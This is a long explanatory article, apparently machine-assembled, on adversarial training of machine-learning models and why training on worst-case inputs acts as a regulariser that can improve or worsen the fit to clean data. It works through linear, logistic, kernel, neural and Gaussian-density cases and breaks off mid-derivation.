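# Why adversarial training can change how well a model fits clean data

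## What are integrity attacks, adversarial training and clean-data likelihood?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model withstand inputs that an attacker has slightly altered. During training, an algorithm searches for a small change to each example that makes the model's prediction worse, and the model then learns from the changed example. Researchers devised the method for image classifiers after finding that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier give the wrong label. It has since spread well beyond images. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers about 100 deep-learning tasks to which people have applied it, including malware detection and text-to-speech.

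Adversarial training also affects how well a model predicts clean data, which is data that nobody has tampered with. Compared with ordinary training, it sometimes improves predictions of new clean data but often worsens them. The reason has more to do with statistics than security. Training on altered examples stops a model from fitting its training data as closely as it could, which helps when a closer fit would have picked up chance patterns in a small sample.

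### Attacks on integrity

Computer security traditionally sorts attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses nearly the same scheme for machine learning. An availability attack disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a system. A privacy attack leaks the system's training data, weights or architecture. The field tends to use "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" because the leak may concern people in the training data as well as the model's own secrets. An integrity attack makes the system perform against its purpose and produce outputs that suit the attacker.

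Attackers can violate integrity during training or after it. In a poisoning attack, they corrupt the training stage, for instance by adding altered examples to the training data so that a certain pattern later triggers a wrong label. In an evasion attack, they alter an input to the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that hide a road sign from a classifier. They also report a case from a commercial detector of phishing pages, where the attackers cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation.

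Adversarial training answers evasion. Poisoning calls for other remedies, and "defence" from here on means a defence against evasion.

### The min-max objective and how attacks solve it

The standard statement of the objective comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

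Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D for the distribution of inputs x and labels y, L for the loss, and S for the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. S usually contains every δ whose coordinates are all at most ε in absolute value, where ε is called the perturbation radius. For an image, the attacker may change every pixel at once, each by up to ε. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. When ε = 0, the objective reduces to that of ordinary training.

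Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so practitioners approximate it. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived by treating the loss as a straight line near x:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel the direction and rate at which the loss rises.
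2. Keep only the sign of each entry. If the loss really were linear, the worst change within the radius would move every pixel the full distance ε in its own bad direction.
3. Add that change to the input: $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$.

This crude method works because many small changes add up. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, the method shifts its output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays fixed. For example, an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so with an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.25, the shift is almost 20. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its changes mostly cancel out. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added noise to digits until they were hardly readable, and a network still classified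 about half of them correctly. It classified none correctly after adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does not assume that the loss is linear over the whole radius. It starts from a random point within the radius, takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, clips the total change to each pixel to at most ε, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. For MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with pixel values up to 255, they used ε = 8 and 7 steps of 2.

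Any attack algorithm finds only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so a model can do well against a weak attack and remain vulnerable to a better one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against a one-step attack. Its accuracy under that attack at ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, but fell to 1.5% when they ran the same attack in many small steps. PGD appears to come much closer to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. This is good evidence, though it can't rule out a rare point with higher loss that gradients don't lead to. On MNIST, their adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack they tried, while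 FGSM alone had cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

The outer step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the altered input and updates the model as usual. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the exact maximum. Real networks meet neither condition, but the adversarial training loss still fell steadily.

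Some researchers train only on adversarial examples, and others mix them with clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight. Kurakin and colleagues made half of each batch adversarial and weighted those examples by 0.3, which gives them about 23% of the weight in the total loss. Mixed training still optimizes the clean loss directly, so any gain in clean fit may disappear when the clean examples are removed.

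### Measuring the fit to clean data

A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to data that somebody has actually observed. A density model assigns a probability density p(x) to the input itself. A classifier assigns p(y|x), the probability of a label given the input, and does not directly provide any figure for x. In both cases the customary score is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better:

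$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i) \qquad\text{or}\qquad -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

For a classifier, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss. It is more informative than accuracy because it depends on how much probability the classifier gives the right label. A probability of 0.99 gives an NLL of 0.01 on that example, while 0.51 gives 0.67, though both predictions count as correct. Adversarial training could therefore improve accuracy and worsen likelihood, or the reverse.

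Natural logarithms give the NLL in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. Image researchers usually divide the NLL by the number of dimensions d, because the total for a large image is hard to interpret on its own. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) defines bits per dimension as the NLL in nats divided by d log 2. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with 3 colour values each, so d is 3,072. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the score as the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value.

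The usual measure for text is perplexity. Singh (2023), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, defines it as the Nth root of the inverse probability of a test text of N words, which equals the exponential of the average NLL per word. An average NLL of 2.08 nats is 2.08 / 0.693 = 3 bits, which gives a perplexity of 2³ = 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Small differences in these averages can correspond to large differences in total probability. An improvement of 0.01 bits per dimension makes a typical CIFAR-10 image nearly two billion times more probable under the model.

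Because pixels take whole-number values, a continuous density can put ever narrower spikes on those values and raise the likelihood without limit, even on test images. To prevent this, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, recommend adding noise to the pixels. With uniform noise, the score becomes a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a discrete model. The choice of noise affects the result, and *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* reports clearly worse likelihoods with uniform noise than with truncated normal noise. Comparing a robust model with an ordinary one therefore requires the same noise for both.

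You also can't judge a model's likelihood by how good its samples look. Theis and colleagues consider mixing a good density model with white noise so that 99% of its samples are noise. This lowers its log-likelihood by at most 4.61 nats per image, while different models of CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats.

### Why only held-out data can show a gain

Everything above can be computed on the training data, to measure how well the model fits examples it has seen, or on held-out data, to measure how well it fits new ones. A lookup table of training images reproduces those images perfectly but gives new ones a very poor likelihood. This is an extreme case of overfitting, where a model fits accidents of its sample and does worse on new data as a result. The generalisation gap is the difference between held-out and training loss. Regularisation is any constraint or penalty that worsens the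 training fit in order to improve the fit to new data. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) recommends average likelihood on held-out data partly because it can detect overfitting. For language models, the lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* likewise prescribe a test set separate from the training data.

Maximum likelihood chooses, within a class of models, the parameters that give the training data the highest likelihood. Call them $\hat\theta$. A defence that picks other parameters $\theta_{\mathrm{rob}}$ from the same class cannot do better on that score:

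$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{train}}(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{train}}(\theta_{\mathrm{rob}})$$

Held-out loss is training loss plus the generalisation gap. Adversarial training gives a clean training loss equal to or higher than that of standard training, so it achieves a lower loss on new clean data only if it narrows the gap by more than it raises the training loss. The same argument holds for a classifier, with p(y|x) in place of p(x).

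The inequality can fail in practice because it assumes that ordinary training has found the best parameters, which it generally hasn't with neural networks. If an adversarially trained network reaches a better clean training loss than its ordinary counterpart, this is probably because the ordinary run stopped too soon or got stuck, and has little to do with regularisation.

Held-out loss also has a minimum, reached by the parameters in the model class that best fit the true distribution. Ordinary training misses these parameters because it uses a finite sample, and the resulting excess loss is its estimation error. A defence moves the parameters toward a different target, which adds bias but may reduce estimation error.

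Suppose a fair coin lands heads three times in a row. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the probability of heads is 1, which gives a perfect training NLL of 0, but the first tail makes the held-out NLL infinite. A more cautious estimate of 0.8 has a worse training NLL of 0.22 nats per toss, but its expected held-out NLL is 0.92, compared with the lowest possible value of 0.69. After three thousand tosses, the maximum-likelihood estimate will very probably be within two percentage points of one half, so a more cautious estimate could hardly improve the held-out NLL.

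### The first reports of a regularising effect

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might serve as a regulariser in the same paper in which they named them. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, refreshed it continuously and mixed it into the MNIST training set. A small two-layer network reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout, which switches off random units during training. They saw an improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's layers, and they described the evidence as preliminary.

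FGSM made larger experiments practical. Goodfellow and colleagues called mixed training "an effective regularizer" and reported that it lowered the MNIST error of a network that already used dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. The difference is ten of the 10,000 test images, or about one standard error. Their stronger result came from enlarging the network until it overfitted slightly, with an error of 1.14%. Adversarial training then lowered the average error over five runs to 0.782%. They had also changed the rule for when to stop training, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the adversarial examples. Random noise and a penalty on the size of the weights failed to reproduce the benefit. They also warned that if a model already underfits its training data, adversarial training would only make the underfitting worse.

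In *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, Nøkland (2015) trained networks only on adversarial examples, with no clean ones. MNIST error was 0.95% for a network with logistic units and 0.78% for one with rectified linear units, compared with 1.60% and 1.40% for ordinary training. But the ordinary-training figures came from other groups' publications and used different settings. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training either lowered or raised a convolutional network's error, depending on how the images were preprocessed.

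These figures are all error rates, so they are only indirect evidence about likelihood. They are consistent with test error being the sum of training error and the generalisation gap, as is the first large-scale result. Kurakin and colleagues found that clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.4% to 77.6% with adversarial training. They suggested that adversarial training lowers test error when labelled examples are few and overfitting is the main problem. The best ImageNet models of the time still had high training error, and for such models a regulariser can raise training error by more than it narrows the gap.

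## Why does training on worst-case inputs act as a penalty on the model?

For a linear model, the attacker's best change to an input has an exact formula. Substituting it into the training objective removes the inner maximisation and leaves the ordinary loss with an extra penalty for large weights. Statisticians have long added such penalties to regression to reduce overfitting, so we can use the linear case to identify which familiar regulariser adversarial training resembles and how strong it is at a given perturbation radius. Neural networks follow the same pattern only approximately.

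### Linear regression and the dual norm

A linear regression predicts a number y as xᵀβ, the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight in β. The residual is r = y − xᵀβ, and ordinary training minimises the average of r². If the noise in y is Gaussian with a known variance, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is r² times a positive constant, plus another constant, so a lower squared error on new data means a higher clean likelihood.

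The worst case within the radius follows in three steps:

1. Changing x to x + δ changes the residual from r to r − δᵀβ.
2. Among all changes with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the largest value of δᵀβ is ε‖β‖\*. Here ‖β‖\* is the dual norm of β, defined as the largest value of uᵀβ over all vectors u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The attacker can also use −δ, which gives −ε‖β‖\*.
3. The attacker picks whichever sign pushes the residual further from zero, so its size grows from |r| to |r| + ε‖β‖\*.

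The inner maximum is therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-(x+\delta)^\top\beta\big)^2=\big(|y-x^\top\beta|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2$$

The dual norm depends on which norm limits the attacker's change. If the attacker may change each coordinate of the input by up to ε (the maximum norm), the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If ε limits the Euclidean length of the change, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of β.

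A linear model with coefficients β = (2, −1) predicts 1 for the input x = (1, 1). If y = 1.5, the residual is 0.5. With ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, the attacker lowers the first input to 0.9 and raises the second to 1.1. The prediction falls to 0.7 and the residual grows to 0.8, which is 0.5 + 0.1 × (2 + 1). With a Euclidean radius of 0.1, the residual would reach only 0.72, which is 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.24, where 2.24 is the Euclidean length of β.

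Multiplying out the square separates the clean loss from the rest:

$$\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2=r^2+2\varepsilon|r|\,\|\beta\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$$

In the example, the squared error of 0.64 is the sum of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.09. The last term is a conventional penalty on the weights. The middle term is less conventional because it multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the residual, so it penalizes large weights more when the model fits badly.

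### How close this comes to lasso and ridge regression

Lasso adds λ‖β‖₁ to the mean squared error, and ridge regression adds λ times the squared Euclidean length of β. Both shrink the weights, and lasso also sets some of them to exactly zero. From the formula, we would expect adversarial training to resemble lasso when the radius is measured in the maximum norm, and ridge regression when it is measured in the Euclidean norm. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) compared the methods on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. As they varied ε and λ, the weights from maximum-norm training and from lasso followed almost indistinguishable paths, and both methods set some weights to exactly zero.

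They also proved that the two coincide under certain conditions. Suppose that every y is positive, that each input averages zero over the sample, and that the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its y. Then no residual is negative, and the average residual equals the average y for all such weights. The middle term becomes a constant multiple of ‖β‖\*, so the objective is the squared error plus a function of the norm alone. Maximum-norm training therefore has the same solution as lasso for some λ, although no formula gives that λ from ε. If the inputs are instead distributed symmetrically around zero, the penalty has approximately the same form.

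Adversarial training stops resembling ridge regression when the radius is large or small. Write X for the matrix with one example in each row. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that all the weights are zero if and only if ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁. For each unit of dual norm, a small step away from zero lowers the squared error at a rate of at most 2‖Xᵀy‖/n, while the middle term raises the objective at a rate of 2ε‖y‖₁/n. Ridge regression has no such threshold because its penalty has zero slope when the weights are zero. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön used the same diabetes data in an earlier paper, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022). They found that Euclidean adversarial training set all ten weights to zero at a radius of about 0.3, whereas the ridge weights declined gradually.

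When the model has more weights than training examples, infinitely many choices of β fit the training data perfectly, and ordinary least squares does not distinguish between them. Adversarial training with a small radius selects the one with the smallest dual norm, called the minimum-norm interpolator. This holds for every radius up to a positive threshold. By contrast, lasso and ridge regression approach a perfect fit only as λ goes to zero.

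The case of a single training example shows why the change is so abrupt. Let y = 1, let x have Euclidean length 1, and consider weights of the form β = ax. The adversarial loss is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². The best a is 1 (a perfect fit) when ε is below 1, and 0 when ε is above 1. Ridge regression instead gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which decreases smoothly from 1 toward 0 as λ grows. With more examples, there is usually a range of radii where the best weights neither fit the data perfectly nor equal zero. Ribeiro and colleagues computed the radius at which the perfect fit should end for 60 simulated examples with 200 inputs each, and the training error rose above zero at that radius.

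Below the threshold, adversarial training therefore regularises the model without raising its training error. This doesn't guarantee good predictions, because a model that fits noisy data perfectly has also fitted the noise, and choosing the smallest such model removes only part of the estimation error.

### A radius that needs no estimate of the noise

According to lasso theory, λ should be proportional to the standard deviation σ of the noise in y, which is usually unknown. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the middle term, averaged over the sample, equals 2ε times the mean absolute residual times ‖β‖\*. The mean absolute residual therefore serves as part of λ. Once a model fits well, this residual is about 0.8σ for Gaussian noise, so the penalty is stronger in noisier data without σ having to be known.

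For maximum-norm training, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the prediction error for any radius above 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁, where e is the vector of noise values and ‖Xᵀe‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of Xᵀe. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. For n examples and p inputs of size at most M, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a radius proportional to M√(log p / n) is enough. The error bound is then of order Mσ√(log p / n), the same as for lasso with its penalty weight λ chosen from the true σ.

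An older method, the square-root lasso, already had this property. It adds the ℓ1 penalty to the square root of the mean squared error rather than to the mean squared error. Both adversarial training and the square-root lasso minimise the error under a worst-case change to the whole input matrix X. Adversarial training limits the size of the change in each row (one example), while the square-root lasso limits it in each column (one input across all examples).

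Ribeiro and colleagues tried the recipe on predicting a trait of wheat plants from their genes. They didn't know the true noise, so they used random Gaussian numbers in its place to compute the radius. The model predicted about as well as a lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation, which involves refitting the model many times to test each candidate λ on held-back data. With 1,000 genetic inputs, adversarial training and lasso at their best settings clearly beat the minimum-norm interpolator, but the advantage shrank as they added more inputs.

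The recommended radius shrinks as 1/√n, so with a hundred times more data it is ten times smaller. A defender can't follow this advice, because the changes an attacker can make don't get smaller as the defender collects more data. Suppose x is always 1 or −1, y = x plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the radius ε stays at 0.1. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training gives a slope of about 0.92 instead of 1, which adds about 0.007 to the squared error on clean data. Ordinary least squares has an expected excess error of 1/n, so it does better once there are more than about 145 examples. If the true slope is zero, however, shrinking the estimate helps at any sample size.

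### The extension to kernels

Linear regression can fit a curve only if someone supplies suitable inputs. Kernel methods apply a linear model to a long, possibly infinite, list of features φ(x). Nobody has to write these features out, because the kernel gives their inner products. The worst-case attack on x is then hard to find exactly, because φ maps the set of allowed changes to a complicated shape.

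Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker change φ(x) directly. The linear derivation then goes through again and gives

$$\big(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|f\|\big)^2$$

where f is the fitted function and ‖f‖ is its norm in the feature space, which tends to be larger for rougher functions. Every small change to x produces some change in φ(x), but many changes in φ(x) correspond to no input at all. The new attacker is therefore at least as strong as one restricted to inputs that move φ(x) by no more than ε, and the formula is an upper bound on the damage from such inputs.

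Adversarial training keeps its advantage over ridge regression in the kernel setting. Let R be the norm of the true function and σ the noise level. With a radius proportional to 1/√n, chosen without knowing σ, the error bound is of order σR/√n. Kernel ridge regression with λ also chosen without knowing σ has a bound of order (σ² + R²)/√n, which is about ten times larger if σ is a tenth of R. These are upper bounds on the error at the training inputs, so they don't prove that adversarial training predicts new data better.

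In experiments on several regression datasets, adversarial kernel training with the default radius did as well as or better than kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated λ. On Abalone, a dataset of sea snail measurements, both explained 57% of the variance in clean test data. Adversarial training explained 56% with the feature-space radius fixed at 0.01, and 38% with it fixed at 0.1. The larger radius did help against attacks. When the attacker could change every input by up to 0.1, the model trained with that radius explained 30% of the variance, while the default model explained 13% and kernel ridge regression did worse than always predicting the mean. For clean data, a well-chosen radius at best removes the need to tune λ here.

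### Logistic regression shifts the margin

Logistic regression is the linear model for classification. With labels y of 1 or −1, it gives the observed label the probability 1/(1 + exp(−y wᵀx)), where w holds the weights. The quantity y wᵀx is called the margin. It is positive when the classifier is right, and larger when the classifier is more confident. The NLL is log(1 + exp(−y wᵀx)), which always falls as the margin rises, so the attacker only has to lower the margin as far as possible. The definition of the dual norm says that this is by ε‖w‖\*, and the worst-case loss is

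$$\log\!\big(1+\exp(-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)\big)$$

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a general version for any convex loss that depends on the input only through a linear score.

An ordinary penalty would add the same amount, λ‖w‖\*, to the loss of every example. Here the norm sits inside the logarithm, where its effect depends on the margin. The following values use ε‖w‖\* = 0.5:

| Margin | Clean loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
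|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 5.504 | 0.497 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.974 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

The loss rises by nearly the full 0.5 on an example that the classifier gets badly wrong, and by almost nothing on one that it gets confidently right. This fits the warning by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial training makes underfitting worse, because a model that underfits has many low-margin examples, and large weights raise the loss most on those.

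Adversarial training may not limit the weights at all. Suppose that some w separates the two classes so well that every margin exceeds ε‖w‖\*. Doubling w doubles both the margins and ε‖w‖\*, so the gap between them doubles and the worst-case loss falls. Training would then keep increasing the weights indefinitely, as ordinary logistic regression does on separable data, and the predicted probabilities would approach 0 and 1. A fixed penalty λ‖w‖\* stops this growth for any positive λ, but adversarial training stops it only when ε is large enough that no w separates the classes under attack.

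### Attackers who share one budget across the data

The penalty on w is fixed if the attacker has a different kind of budget. In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the attacker replaces the whole training distribution with a nearby one, and training minimises the expected loss under the worst replacement. Closeness is often measured by the Wasserstein distance. For order 1, this is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Order 2 uses the root mean square distance, and order ∞ uses the longest distance any of it travels.

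*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) makes explicit that adversarial training is the case of order ∞. If no example can move further than ε, the attacker does best by moving each one separately to the point within that radius where the loss is highest.

With order 1, only the average matters, so the attacker can leave 99.9% of the probability where it is and move the remaining 0.1% a distance of 1,000ε. That far out on the wrong side, the logistic loss rises almost in a straight line with a slope of 1 in the margin. In the limit, the attacker adds exactly ε‖w‖\* to the average loss, however well the model classifies the original examples:

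$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log(1+e^{-y w^\top x})\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\big)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

Here Pₙ is the training distribution, Q is the attacker's replacement and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance of order 1. Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change labels, and this simple equality fails if the attacker can.

For nonlinear models, the corresponding quantity is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the steepest rate at which the loss changes anywhere in the input space. The worst expected loss under order 1 is at most the ordinary loss plus ε times this constant. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that this bound is exact if the loss also reaches its steepest rate at infinity, as the logistic loss does. The constant is hard to compute for a general loss,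 as *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out. It can also reflect steep regions far from any data, so penalizing it may constrain a model where no input ever falls.

### Neural networks and the input gradient

A neural network has no single weight vector whose norm determines the attack. Close to a given input, though, its loss is roughly linear:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\delta^\top\nabla_xL(x)$$

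The gradient now plays the part that β played in linear regression, and the same argument about the dual norm gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_*$$

To first order, adversarial training therefore penalises the slope of the loss at each training input. For a maximum-norm attacker, the penalty is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and the FGSM step attains it. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, note that this norm is never smaller than the Euclidean one, so at equal ε a maximum-norm attacker has a stronger smoothing effect than a Euclidean one. They also give the penalty for a classifier trained on cross-entropy, which is ε times the norm of the gradient of the correct label's probability, divided by that probability. Examples whose correct label gets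 a low probability can thus have a large penalty, much as low-margin examples do in logistic regression.

Gao and colleagues bounded the error of this approximation. If the gradient changes smoothly with the input, the error shrinks faster than ε as ε goes to zero, typically like ε². Their result also covers the other Wasserstein orders. The penalty is the mean of the gradient norms over the training examples for order ∞, and their root mean square for order 2.

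Training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial examples halves the penalty, because half of the loss comes from unaltered inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this to connect mixed training with double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun published in 1991. Double backpropagation adds a penalty on the Euclidean norm of the input gradient. Drucker and LeCun argued that a classifier slightly less sensitive to its inputs should generalise better, and were not considering attackers. People later noticed the same effect on clean data as a side effect of adversarial training.

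Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tested whether the approximation holds in practice. They trained convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 using gradient penalties, one-step adversarial examples or PGD, each at many strengths. With the strengths on a common scale, the methods gave almost the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability to attack. The test attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, compared with about 3% in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, so the agreement is best established for small changes.

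They also found that the average gradient norm fell on the training images during training but rose on the test images. The penalty acts at the training inputs, so the loss need not be as flat around new ones. This limits how much a neural network can gain on clean data from a penalty that looks effective on the training set.

### Random noise gives a weaker and different penalty

Adding random noise to the training inputs is an older way of regularising a network. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the penalty that it implies. Suppose the noise is independent for each input, with mean zero and variance η². Expanding the squared error around x gives terms proportional to the noise, which average to zero, and terms proportional to its square, which leave two penalties multiplied by η². One is the sum of the squared derivatives of the output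 with respect to the inputs. The other is the residual times the curvature of the output.

The curvature term is a problem because it can be negative. Bishop showed that, for a flexible network and a large dataset, it vanishes to this order at the minimum of the objective, where the network's output is close to the average of y for each x and the residuals cancel. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) drops the term by assuming instead that the network fits its training points almost exactly, so each residual is close to zero. Either way, the remaining penalty favours functions that are flat around the data. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, Bishop obtained the same penalty with each squared derivative divided by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability.

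In linear regression, random noise adds exactly η² times the squared Euclidean length of β to the expected squared error, which is the ridge regression penalty. In the earlier example, β = (2, −1) and the residual is 0.5. If each input is independently and equally likely to go up or down by 0.1, the four equally likely residuals are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their mean square is 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the clean inputs and 0.64 under attack. The attack produces a larger error because the attacker always picks the residual of 0.8, while random noise averages over all four.

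The gap widens with the number of inputs, since the attacker's changes add up and random ones mostly cancel. If a model has p inputs with weights of equal size, random noise typically shifts the prediction by only 1/√p as much as a maximum-norm attacker does, which is 1/28 for an MNIST image. Noise and adversarial training therefore regularise with different strengths at the same ε, so comparing them at a single ε gives only weak evidence of which is the better regulariser.

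The adversarial penalty grows in proportion to ε when ε is small, while the noise penalty grows in proportion to η². In regression, the adversarial penalty also depends on the residual, whereas the noise penalty in Bishop's final form for the squared error does not. Random noise regularises only on average, so it takes many draws for each example. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) found that, for a network whose first layer is random and fixed, Gaussian noise becomes equivalent to a weighted ridge penalty as the number of draws goes to infinity.

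### Penalising the most sensitive direction

The gradient of the loss is a single direction, but an attacker may change any of a classifier's many outputs. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of all the outputs with respect to all the inputs. Its operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change to the input. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that a certain form of adversarial training is equivalent to penalizing this norm at each training input.

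The proof rests on the way PGD works. Each step passes the current change forward through the network and then passes a gradient back. In the region where the network is linear, repeating this is essentially the power method, a standard algorithm for finding the direction that a matrix stretches most. The equivalence is exact under three conditions:

- The attack maximises the distance between the network's raw outputs for the clean and the altered input, not the cross-entropy.
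- The radius is small enough that the network is exactly linear within it.
- The step size goes to infinity, with each step projected back to the allowed radius.

Practical adversarial training meets none of these conditions exactly, so Roth and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with either PGD or the operator-norm penalty. The two kinds of network were about equally robust, and both had much smaller stretching factors than an ordinary network. Both also stayed close to linear up to about the radius used in training, so the approximation holds better for an adversarially trained network than an ordinary network would suggest. A penalty on each layer's weight matrix, which ignores where the data lie, had almost no effect. The experiment can't show whether the two methods affect clean accuracy equally, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty to make clean test accuracy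 match.

### Where the equivalence fails

All the results for neural networks rely on a small radius. At a larger radius, the first-order formula can fail badly, as in logistic regression, where the exact increase in loss is known. For an example with a margin of 5, the slope of the loss is only 0.0067. If the attacker can lower the margin by 5, the formula predicts an increase of 0.03, but the actual increase is 0.69, because the loss is nearly flat at the example and steep a short distance away. With ε‖w‖\* = 0.5, the formula predicts increases of 0.497, 0.250 and 0.003 for the three margins in the table above, and all three are fairly close to the exact values.

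A deep network can curve far more sharply than a logistic loss. Its loss could have a gradient of zero at every training example and still rise steeply a short distance away. A gradient penalty would then be zero, but a good attack would still find a large loss for adversarial training to reduce. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate for changes of finite size, although those terms didn't dominate in their experiments.

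A weak attack is another source of failure. The training loss includes only the damage the attack algorithm finds, so a network can lower it either by becoming less sensitive or by becoming harder to attack with that algorithm. The second is impossible for a linear model, because one FGSM step finds the exact maximum, but possible for a curved network. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet classifier resisted one-step attacks but not attacks in many small steps, so whatever regularisation it received had not made it flat across the whole radius.

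Roth and colleagues explain such failures with the power method, in which one step is generally too few to find the most sensitive direction. They conclude that neither one-step training nor a gradient penalty protects a network well enough against attacks with many steps. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that both did about as well as PGD. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the size of the attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, whereas Roth and colleagues chose a radius at which almost every attack on an ordinary network succeeded. The gradient penalty describes adversarial training well at the smaller size, but it is doubtful that it does so at the larger one.

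## How can robust training improve a density fitted to few samples?

An attacker of a density model moves a data point to where the model gives it a lower density, since there is no label to exploit. If the density has a single peak, this generally means moving the point away from the centre. Training on the moved points therefore produces a wider density than training on the originals. The extra width helps on new clean data if the original fit was too narrow, as is common with small samples. For a single Gaussian, we can calculate how much widening is worthwhile.

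### The worst case for one Gaussian

Suppose the data come from a Gaussian with a known mean μ and an unknown variance σ². A model with variance v gives a point x the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathrm{NLL}(x)=\tfrac12\log(2\pi v)+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2v}$$

Ordinary maximum likelihood sets v to the average squared deviation from μ, written v̂. An attacker who may move each point by up to ε does most damage by pushing it directly outward, so that |x − μ| grows to |x − μ| + ε. This is the best attack whatever the value of v, so the min-max problem has an exact solution:

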